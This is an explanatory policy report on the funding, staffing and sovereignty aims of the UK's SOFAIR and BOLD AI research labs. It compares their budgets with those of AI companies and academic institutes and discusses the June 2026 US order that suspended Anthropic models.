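The March plan of £40 million over six years averaged £6.7 million a year, and the June total of up to £60 million averages up to £10 million. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of that went on research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). At $1.33 to the pound, that is £14.3 billion, or £39 million a day, which is almost as much as the lab's original budget for all six years.

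Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Doubling that and converting to pounds gives about £13.5 billion for the year, which is too low because the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. It has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

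These comparisons are unfair in some ways. Anthropic's figure presumably includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers, and much of OpenAI's research budget goes on developing products, which the British labs are not trying to do. The £60 million also leaves out the universities' share of about £14 million and the free computing, worth about £75 million if both labs have the full allocation. Including these, the two labs have about £149 million, or £25 million a year, and OpenAI's research budget is still nearly 600 times as large.

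The companies can also outspend the labs on looking for new ideas, because they don't spend all their money on enlarging known designs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and unreleased models, and only a small part on the final training of the models it released.

### How does the programme compare with other public and academic funding?

By the standards of university research, the budget looks much more respectable:

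| Programme | Funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| March plan, one lab | £40 million over 6 years | £6.7 million |
| June plan, two labs | £60 million over 6 years | £10 million |
| Nine UKRI AI research hubs | £80 million over 5 years | £16 million |
| Alan Turing Institute, core grant | £100 million over 5 years | £20 million |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | – | £66 million |
| ARIA, all fields | At least £1 billion over 4 years | £250 million |
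| A typical US National Science Foundation (NSF) AI institute | $20 million over 5 years | £3 million |
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | $500 million over 15 years | £25 million |

Each of the new labs can receive about £5 million a year, which is nearly three times as much as the average UKRI hub gets and more than a typical NSF institute gets. The American programme is much larger overall, though. ARNI, an NSF institute at Columbia University, puts the total investment in the NSF institutes at close to half a billion dollars.

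The Kempner Institute is probably the closest foreign comparison, since it also studies the foundations of intelligence, although it covers brains as well as machines. Priscilla Chan, Mark Zuckerberg and their philanthropic organisation paid for its creation in 2021, and it has one of the world's largest academic computing clusters, according to the Kempner Institute's *About the Kempner*. The cluster had 528 GPUs in 2024, while SOFAIR and BOLD together can probably keep about 456 running all year on the AIRR. The Kempner's gift has to cover its computing, so it is fairest to compare its £25 million a year with the £25 million a year that the two British labs have when computing and university contributions are included. Between them, the two labs have roughly the resources of one very well-endowed American institute.

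The larger British bodies do different jobs. ARIA, for example, funds work ranging from climate science to brain implants. But one ARIA programme, Scaling Compute, has £42 million for new hardware intended to make AI computing over a thousand times cheaper. That is about as much as the government first offered for all of the new lab's work.

The government has also committed larger sums to AI projects with a more immediate purpose. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports £100 million of public money for a single lab, plus up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in credits and model access. Tech.eu's *UK government commits £40M to discover AI “breakthroughs” in new AI lab* (2026) contrasts the £40 million announced in March with the nearly £500 million behind the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies.

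### How did people react to the sum?

Few named researchers seem to have criticised the amount in public. The trade publication Capacity came close to criticising it when it asked whether Britain could realistically catch up with the United States and China. It argued that the country had talented researchers but too little capital, too few ways for companies to grow and too little computing power of its own. A £40 million research grant does almost nothing to provide capital or help companies grow. Even so, Capacity ended by calling the lab a long-term bet, as ministers had.

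Most of the praise came from people connected to the programme. Raia Hadsell, who welcomed it in March, chaired the selection panel. Iain Dunning, head of AI at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, called BOLD's focus on fundamentals "valuable and essential", according to the University of Oxford, but his firm is one of BOLD's allies. His view is still of some interest because trading firms compete with AI companies for staff and know what the research costs.

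BOLD's director, Jakob Foerster, told UKRI that the UK cannot win the global AI race by trying to outspend the largest technology companies, so BOLD will look for more efficient ways to build AI. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* presented the whole programme in the same way.

Two years earlier, EPSRC's head, Charlotte Deane, had taken a more modest position in Times Higher Education's *Keeping up with big tech on AI research 'never about competition'* (2024). Deane said universities would not try to build the perfect language model, but could study subjects such as uncertainty and how a model reaches its answers. Foerster treats new ideas as another way to win the race, whereas Deane's position requires only that universities do useful work that companies neglect, which is much easier to achieve with £10 million a year.

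### Have small teams produced methods that companies use?

They have, often with very little computing. The table gives the computing used in one important published run in each case. The GPUs range from gaming cards sold in 2010 to modern data-centre chips, so the hours are only a rough guide.

| Method or model | Developed by | Year | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | University of Toronto | 2012 | About 260 |
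| Transformer | Google | 2017 | About 670 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | About 3.1 million |
| FlashAttention | Stanford University and the University at Buffalo | 2022 | About 1,300 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generation) | German universities with Runway and Stability AI | 2022 | 150,000 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford University | 2023 | About 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek | 2025 | 147,000, plus 2.8 million for the base model |

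AlexNet led much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards.

FlashAttention saves time by moving less data. The usual software for attention wrote every comparison score to the GPU's main memory and then read it back. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that is 16.8 million scores, or 34 MB, for each of the many attention calculations in a model. Moving this data took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the text in blocks small enough for the GPU's much faster on-chip memory, and keeps running totals so it never stores the full set of scores. It gives the same answer as ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

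In one test, the team trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2 on eight GPUs in 6.9 days, compared with 21 days using a widely used program. At the government's price of about £3.10 per GPU hour, the faster run would cost around £4,100. The PyTorch toolkit included the method within a year.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) simplified the training that makes a chatbot's answers more useful. Developers had been collecting pairs of answers, asking people which they preferred, training a second model to predict those preferences and then using reinforcement learning to improve the chatbot. The Stanford team worked out how to train the chatbot directly on the pairs, by reducing this quantity:

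loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model may move from where it started. At first π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

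The Stanford team's published example of DPO, on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, takes about four hours on four GPUs, which would cost a little over £50. Meta used DPO the following year to train Llama 3. But the team depended on models that other organisations had paid to pretrain and then released. SOFAIR plans to train its own model from scratch, so it will not have that saving.

Salaries cost far more than computing in projects like these. Neither team has published a full budget, but employing five people for a year would cost £520,000 to £720,000 at the British rates estimated earlier. Each lab could fund several such projects a year.

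### What did the companies contribute?

Researchers at Google developed the transformer and trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight GPUs. A good university group could have paid for that run. The design built on attention, which researchers in Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014. Google's advantages were probably that it had many experienced researchers and engineers in one place and could afford many more trials than it published. BOLD's plan to merge five groups is a sensible attempt to copy the first of these advantages.

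Other discoveries did need scale. OpenAI found with GPT-3 that a large enough language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Smaller models did this poorly, so nobody could have demonstrated it properly on eight GPUs. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing cost $4.6 million, or about £3.5 million. With today's chips, the same run would take about a tenth of one lab's yearly allocation. A university can now run an experiment that only a few companies could attempt in 2020, but those companies now run much larger ones.

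Stable Diffusion falls between these cases. Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg developed the method with the company Runway, and another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing to train the model. Training took 150,000 GPU hours, which would be 7.5% of a lab's yearly allocation. SOFAIR or BOLD could therefore run a project of that size without a company supplying the computing.

This history supports Foerster's claim that a small budget can produce influential ideas. It is poor evidence of how often that happens, because these methods are famous for having worked. Many other groups with similar funding produced nothing that companies adopted, and the published runs exclude earlier failed attempts.

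It also gives little support to the idea that better methods will help Britain win a race. Companies adopted FlashAttention and DPO for free and used them with far more computing power than Stanford had. If BOLD halved the cost of training, it would save about £3 million a year on computing, while OpenAI could save billions. The discovery would make AI cheaper for everyone, which is a good reason to fund the research, but the largest companies would still be ahead.

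Funding may also become more useful for generating ideas. Recursive, a start-up building AI to do AI research, has signed a multi-year cloud contract worth $410 million (about £308 million), according to Amazon (2026). That is more than five times the most that both British labs can receive. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, says its system can already outperform years of human work on improving AI software. He is promoting his own company, but if automated research works as well as he hopes, labs with more computing will also be able to produce more ideas.

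### Who else is hiring?

The middle of BOLD's pay range for fellows, about £75,000, is good for a university researcher. Deane conceded in 2024 that there was "no point in pretending" universities could compete on salaries. Large companies were then offering AI engineers high six-figure sums, and the top offers have since become much larger. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (about £75 million), each more than the entire programme's budget. Meta disputed how common such offers were.

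Matching even ordinary industry pay would be a poor use of the grant. Raising the pay of 12 fellows from £75,000 to £300,000 would add £2.7 million a year before pension and tax contributions, about two-thirds of what EPSRC pays annually under the first research grant.

Most new researchers already choose industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates in North America went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In Britain, several new companies now offer something closer to the labs' own pitch, a small team with the freedom to try unusual ideas:

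| Company | Main interest | Latest known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence, London | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion (£830 million) |
| Emulate, UK | Simulating the physical world | Up to $700 million (£530 million), under discussion in September |
| Recursive, London | AI that improves AI | $650 million (£490 million) |
| Hiverge, Cambridge | Discovering algorithms | $40 million (£30 million) |
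| Metis Reasoning, London | Hallucination and overreaching agents | Reportedly raising a large round |

Hiverge raised by far the least of the companies with a known figure, yet it raised as much in one round as BOLD can receive in six years. *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026) reports that Hiverge's founders built two of Google DeepMind's systems for discovering algorithms. Emulate's terms were not final when *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported them.

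The companies also work on some of the same subjects as the labs. Butcher (2026) reports in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* that Metis is working on hallucinations, one of the faults on the government's list. Ineffable's founder, David Silver, is committed to reinforcement learning, the speciality of several BOLD groups. Ineffable has hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues and the former research head of another London AI company, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Kahn describes a wave of departures from DeepMind that might have helped the universities recruit, but the people Kahn names have gone to rival companies and start-ups.

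### A BOLD leader with a much larger start-up

Tim Rocktäschel, one of BOLD's leaders, also co-founded Recursive. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) reported in April that the company had about 20 people, so the $500m came to £19 million for each of them at the time. BOLD's maximum of £30 million comes to £375,000 for each of its 80 or so researchers, spread over six years.

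Recursive wants to automate the scientific method completely, starting with AI research, according to The Decoder. BOLD also wants to use AI for research, but to help people do it. Nvidia and AMD are BOLD partners, and both have invested in Recursive, AMD through its investment arm.

Holding both jobs could benefit BOLD. Rocktäschel can tell its researchers what a well-funded company finds difficult, and might have left academia if UCL had insisted on a choice. Deane has said that UKRI should make it easier to work in universities and companies at the same time. But BOLD has promised to publish its work, while Recursive's investors will expect the company to keep some of its best ideas private. A student with a promising result could face pressure to take it to Recursive. There is no evidence that this has happened, but neither BOLD nor UCL seems to have published how Rocktäschel divides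 time between the two jobs, or who owns ideas that could belong to either organisation. EPSRC should settle both questions before it awards the five-year grant.

### Can fellowships hold people?

Some researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own problems and publish the results. Deane said the doctoral students in her group make "active choices" about where they want to be. BOLD is counting on attracting such researchers, and its offer of plentiful computing removes one of the usual reasons for leaving a university.

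However, a 12-month contract is a weak way to keep researchers. In earlier rounds, UKRI's Turing AI Fellowships lasted up to five years, long enough to build a research group. Two of the fellowships went to Oxford academics in November, according to the University of Oxford's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026).

BOLD may have more success attracting people who do not intend to stay. According to ELLIS, it would also host researchers on sabbatical, who could bring industry experience to Oxford or London for a year without giving up their jobs. Losing people later is not always a failure, since they may keep publishing. Tri Dao, the first author of FlashAttention, became chief scientist of the company Together AI and a professor at Princeton, and went on publishing improved versions of the method.

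For fellows who do want to stay, longer contracts are probably the most useful thing BOLD could offer. If it passes its review, it could extend them to three or four years, which would cost no more per year than the present ones.

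## Does the programme make Britain less dependent on American AI companies?

SOFAIR and BOLD could make British organisations slightly less dependent on American AI companies from around 2028, mainly by publishing models that people can run on their own computers. They can do little about the American chips in Britain's supercomputers, the foreign money behind its start-ups or the reach of US law. The government has given the job of building up British AI companies to a separate body, Sovereign AI, which has more than eight times as much money.

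### Where did the claim come from?

The UK government did not use the word "sovereign" or name any company as a rival when it announced the lab on 4 March. It mentioned Google DeepMind only as Raia Hadsell's employer. The closest it came to discussing sovereignty was Kanishka Narayan's remark that Britain could build its own values into AI if it made the breakthroughs.

The press went further. BOL News described a plan for "sovereign AI" that would reduce Britain's reliance on Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. BTW Media, repeating a report in The News, wrote of technological independence, and Tech.eu wrote of Britain's "sovereign AI credentials".

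This framing probably spread from the Financial Times. *UK Government Launches £40 Million AI Research Lab to Challenge US Dominance* (Park, 2026) credits the newspaper for a same-day story about "tech independence" and American technology giants. Madhumita Murgia's report in the Financial Times also compared the lab to ARIA, the government's funder of high-risk research. BOL News made the same comparison, which is not in the press release. It also reported comments from Narayan that are not in the release, such as that researchers in Britain can work without heavy influence from the government or large corporations. Narayan therefore seems to have given an interview, and it is unclear whether the minister or the Financial Times first raised sovereignty.

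It would have fitted Narayan's views. Narayan (2026) argued in February, in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, that Britain could not demand more influence over technology until it owned more of it.

By 23 June, reducing dependence was part of the official language. In *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, Narayan spoke of "reducing reliance on others". David Barber said SOFAIR's open-source models would reduce dependency on a small number of providers and boost UK sovereignty, and Jakob Foerster hoped BOLD would help secure "sovereign capability". UKRI added the aim of relying less on remote data centres, but none of the four named an American company.

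Eleven days earlier, a US government order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. That probably made sovereignty a more attractive theme, but Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had already raised it in April. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), she said that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

Ministers did not treat the lab as a large part of their sovereignty policy. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Of that, £500 million was for companies and £1.1 billion was for hardware. The total does not include the lab, and it is separate from the budget of UKRI's AI strategy, which is also £1.6 billion.

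### Why did Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US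 Order* (2026).

The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this exposed no special danger, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. A group of American organisations had received permission to use Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

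The British government had asked for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which credits The Telegraph. Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* reports that G7 leaders also discussed access for "trusted partners". The US government eventually lifted the restriction for everyone.

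Hazell, writing while the models were still unavailable, called the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The episode is strong evidence of a legal risk, since a close ally lost access within hours and could not negotiate an exception. The evidence of practical harm is weaker. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on sale for only three days and they could still use Anthropic's older ones. A ban that lasted a year, or covered every model from a large supplier, would do much more damage.

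Such a ban is possible. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month, at the US government's request. An American official later told Congress that the Anthropic order had gone ahead without a review by other agencies and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach volatile.

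The order may also have been open to legal challenge. According to The Next Web, export specialists told Reuters it is doubtful that the company exports anything, because customers use these models remotely. Earlier American controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). For a British hospital, a contract with a second American company would help if the first company failed, but not if the US government restricted both. A model on the hospital's own computers would help in either case. It could be less capable than Fable 5, as long as it kept essential work going for a few weeks or months.

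Neither British lab had a model to offer in June. Other open-weight models were already available, so the labs would add to British users' choices rather than provide the first alternative.

### Which kinds of dependence could the labs reduce?

Britain depends on American companies in several ways, and the labs would affect some of these much sooner than others. The dates below are rough estimates that assume both labs pass their reviews.

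| Layer | Present dependence | What the labs could change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The main public machines use American designs | Make AI work well on more kinds of chip | After 2028 |
| Data centres | A few companies control most AI computing | Let more people run models locally | From about 2028 |
| Models | American companies make many of the most capable ones | Provide free alternatives for routine work | From about 2028 |
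| Talent | American companies employ many researchers in London | Train at least 20 doctoral students | From about 2030 |
| Capital | Fast-growing companies often need foreign investors | Create new companies | 5 to 10 years |
| Legal control | US orders can cut off models and chips | Provide models that nobody can switch off remotely | From the first release |

Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips and Zenith uses AMD's, and both companies support BOLD. If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, these machines would keep running, but repairs, software support and replacements would become difficult. Britain would have years to respond, compared with the few hours Anthropic's customers had.

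Research from BOLD could help several British companies that design chips for inference, which means running a finished model. These chips are often poorly suited to backpropagation, the standard way to train models. Evolution strategies such as EGGROLL only need to run the model many times, so inference chips could in principle train models too. Fine-tuning is the more realistic use, since EGGROLL has needed far too much computing to train language models from scratch. BOLD could test this on the AIRR's first new inference chips, which should arrive in early 2028.

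Five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing, according to *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*. Building data centres in Britain only partly solves this, because an American company that owns a British data centre still has to obey American law. A model that runs on a laptop or a hospital's own server avoids the problem, and SOFAIR's plans for such models are the ones that best fit UKRI's aims. Such a model would suit routine jobs such as summarising letters, but it would not replace the most capable American models for difficult programming or research, because neither lab has enough computing to train a model of that size.

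Some people want the government to train a national model directly. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". At the government's price of about £3.10 per GPU hour, £10 million would buy 3.2 million hours, enough for around 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Such a model could be a useful fallback, particularly with data from the BBC and the Met Office, but it would not be a frontier model. The minister promised only to raise the proposal with the department.

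People trained in Britain may not work for British companies. OpenAI has said that London will be its biggest hub outside the United States, according to Capacity, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also recruit there. Some of the labs' students will probably join these companies. Those jobs keep skills in the country, but the June order also applied to foreign staff. A British researcher in Anthropic's London office therefore could not use the company's newest models.

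UKRI expects both labs to produce spin-out companies, and foreign investors may eventually buy the best of them. Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and the AI Now Institute notes that the purchase attracted little political attention in Britain. Ministers can now block such a sale on national security grounds, but the company would still need to find money to grow.

The labs can reduce users' exposure to American law, which they cannot change, by publishing model weights. No government can remotely withdraw a copy once a user has downloaded it. This protects only that version, and the user would still need suitable hardware and someone to maintain the software.

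### Does publishing the research help Britain or its competitors?

The programme helps both Britain and American AI companies. American companies could adopt the labs' methods for free, as they did with FlashAttention, and sell the improved models to British customers. Open-source models could still reduce dependency, as Barber claims, because users are less dependent when they have an acceptable alternative, even if it isn't the best product.

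Suppose a free model can do 60% of a council's AI work well enough, and the best American model can do 90%. A British discovery then improves both by ten percentage points. The American model is still 30 points ahead, so the council will probably keep paying for it. But if the supplier withdrew the American model, the council could continue 70% of the work with the free one, instead of 60%. It would also be in a stronger position to negotiate the price.

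Free models from abroad could provide much of the same protection. Tarassenko warned the Lords against relying on Chinese ones, "for obvious reasons". China could not switch off a downloaded copy, so the more serious concerns are hidden faults, political bias and the possibility that Chinese companies will stop publishing their best models. SOFAIR could improve on these models by publishing its training data and methods as well as the weights, so that technical staff at a hospital or bank could examine how the lab made the model.

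Somebody would also have to maintain the model. A bank needs security fixes, technical support and confidence that the model will not be out of date in a year. The labs' grants pay for research, and neither lab appears to have published a plan for long-term service. A company could provide it, possibly one spun out of the labs.

Open publication fits less well with the government's definition of sovereignty. The minister in the Lords defined it as having leverage over important parts of the technology by offering technologies "that no one else can live without". A lab cannot use a method as leverage after publishing it. Britain would keep the people who understand the method best and perhaps a lead of a year or two in using it.

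Arm is an example of the leverage that ministers have in mind. The Cambridge company licenses the designs for most of the world's smartphone processors. The Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI also contain processor cores that Arm designed, so Nvidia depends on British engineering too. But Arm's influence comes from owning and licensing its designs, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company in 2016. Even a widely needed technology therefore does not automatically give the British government much control.

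### Would it be better to work with American companies?

Ministers think Britain can develop its own AI while still using overseas models. Kendall said that sovereignty was not about isolationism and that Britain should be "building the best as well as using the best". According to Hazell, Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

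Britain has good reasons to work with American AI companies. They make many of the best models, and a British business that avoided those models on principle could fall behind its competitors. The American companies also employ people in Britain and pay for some research there. Good relations with them gave the AI Security Institute access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, which allowed the government to warn British companies about the risks.

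This cooperation is voluntary, though, and it became less dependable within months. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest model for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's good relations with Washington had not secured it an exemption in June either.

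The sensible course is to use American models where they are clearly better and keep a tested alternative for work that cannot stop. The labs fit this approach well because they do not require anyone to buy British models, and they cost little compared with what the country already spends on AI.

### Do customers and companies matter more than research?

They probably do over the next few years. A new training method doesn't affect a hospital until someone turns it into a product and the hospital buys it. Kendall's plans for faster adoption of AI began with over £200 million of government money, more than three times the labs' maximum funding.

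The history of Arm, which ministers often cite, supports the case for customers. In 1981, Acorn Computers won the contract to make the BBC Micro, a computer for the BBC's national computer literacy programme. Acorn later helped set up Arm. Narayan attributes part of Arm's success to the BBC's purchase and to people from the chip maker Inmos.

Inmos is a more mixed example. The government invested £50 million in it in 1978, worth roughly £300 million today, or about five times what SOFAIR and BOLD can receive. The company made innovative chips for parallel computing but did not survive as an independent business, which Narayan blames on selling it too early. Its staff and its factory in Wales helped create today's British semiconductor industry. Public investment in research and skills can bring large benefits after the original organisation has gone, but they can take decades to appear.

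More adoption of AI could also increase Britain's dependence. The public sector already relies heavily on American technology, as Hazell points out, and a rush to adopt AI would mostly mean buying more American technology. The government could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers of important public services to show that they can switch to another model, including one that runs on British computers. This requirement would create demand for the kind of model SOFAIR wants to build, without forcing anyone to use it.

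### How is Sovereign AI different?

Sovereign AI, which ministers earlier called the Sovereign AI Unit, is a £500 million government fund that invests in British AI companies. The Treasury added £60 million to it in October. James Wise, a venture capital investor, chairs the fund. Kendall launched it in April and said its investment committee would choose companies without political interference and as quickly as a private fund would.

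The labs receive grants for research that may never produce a product, and they have promised to publish it. Sovereign AI buys stakes in companies, which can keep their best ideas private and make money from them. This is a more direct way to get the leverage ministers want. Sovereign AI also offers companies time on public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help with the legal costs of becoming a British company.

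Kendall named the first three investments below in speeches, and ministers announced the others separately:

| Company | Main work | Layer of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Infrastructure for running AI | Chips and data centres |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | Models |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Use of AI in medicine |
| Cosine | Models for programming | Models |
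| Fractile | Inference chips | Chips |

The fund and the state-owned British Business Bank jointly invested in Fractile in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). By the April launch, the fund had also signed five agreements giving it first refusal when companies next raised money. It runs a separate grants programme for shared assets such as datasets and automated laboratories. The law firm CMS judged this useful, but not large enough to settle arguments about digital sovereignty.

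Cosine is the closest to providing a replacement for an American model. It is developing Lumen Sovereign, a model for programming, on Isambard-AI, with supporters including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). Cosine planned to deliver it in late 2026, years before either lab is likely to have a comparable product. It could move this quickly partly because it started from an existing model.

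Some of the other choices show how hard it is to separate British AI from American companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs. Ineffable has raised more than Sovereign AI's entire budget, so the fund can own only a small part of it. A minority stake gives the government a share of any profits and some influence, but it does not ensure that the company will stay British-owned.

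The two programmes could still support each other. If a SOFAIR or BOLD researcher starts a company, Sovereign AI could provide its first investment and computing time, and the government could become an early customer. The lab would already have published the underlying research, so the company would need some other advantage, such as specialist software, better data or the people who know the method best.
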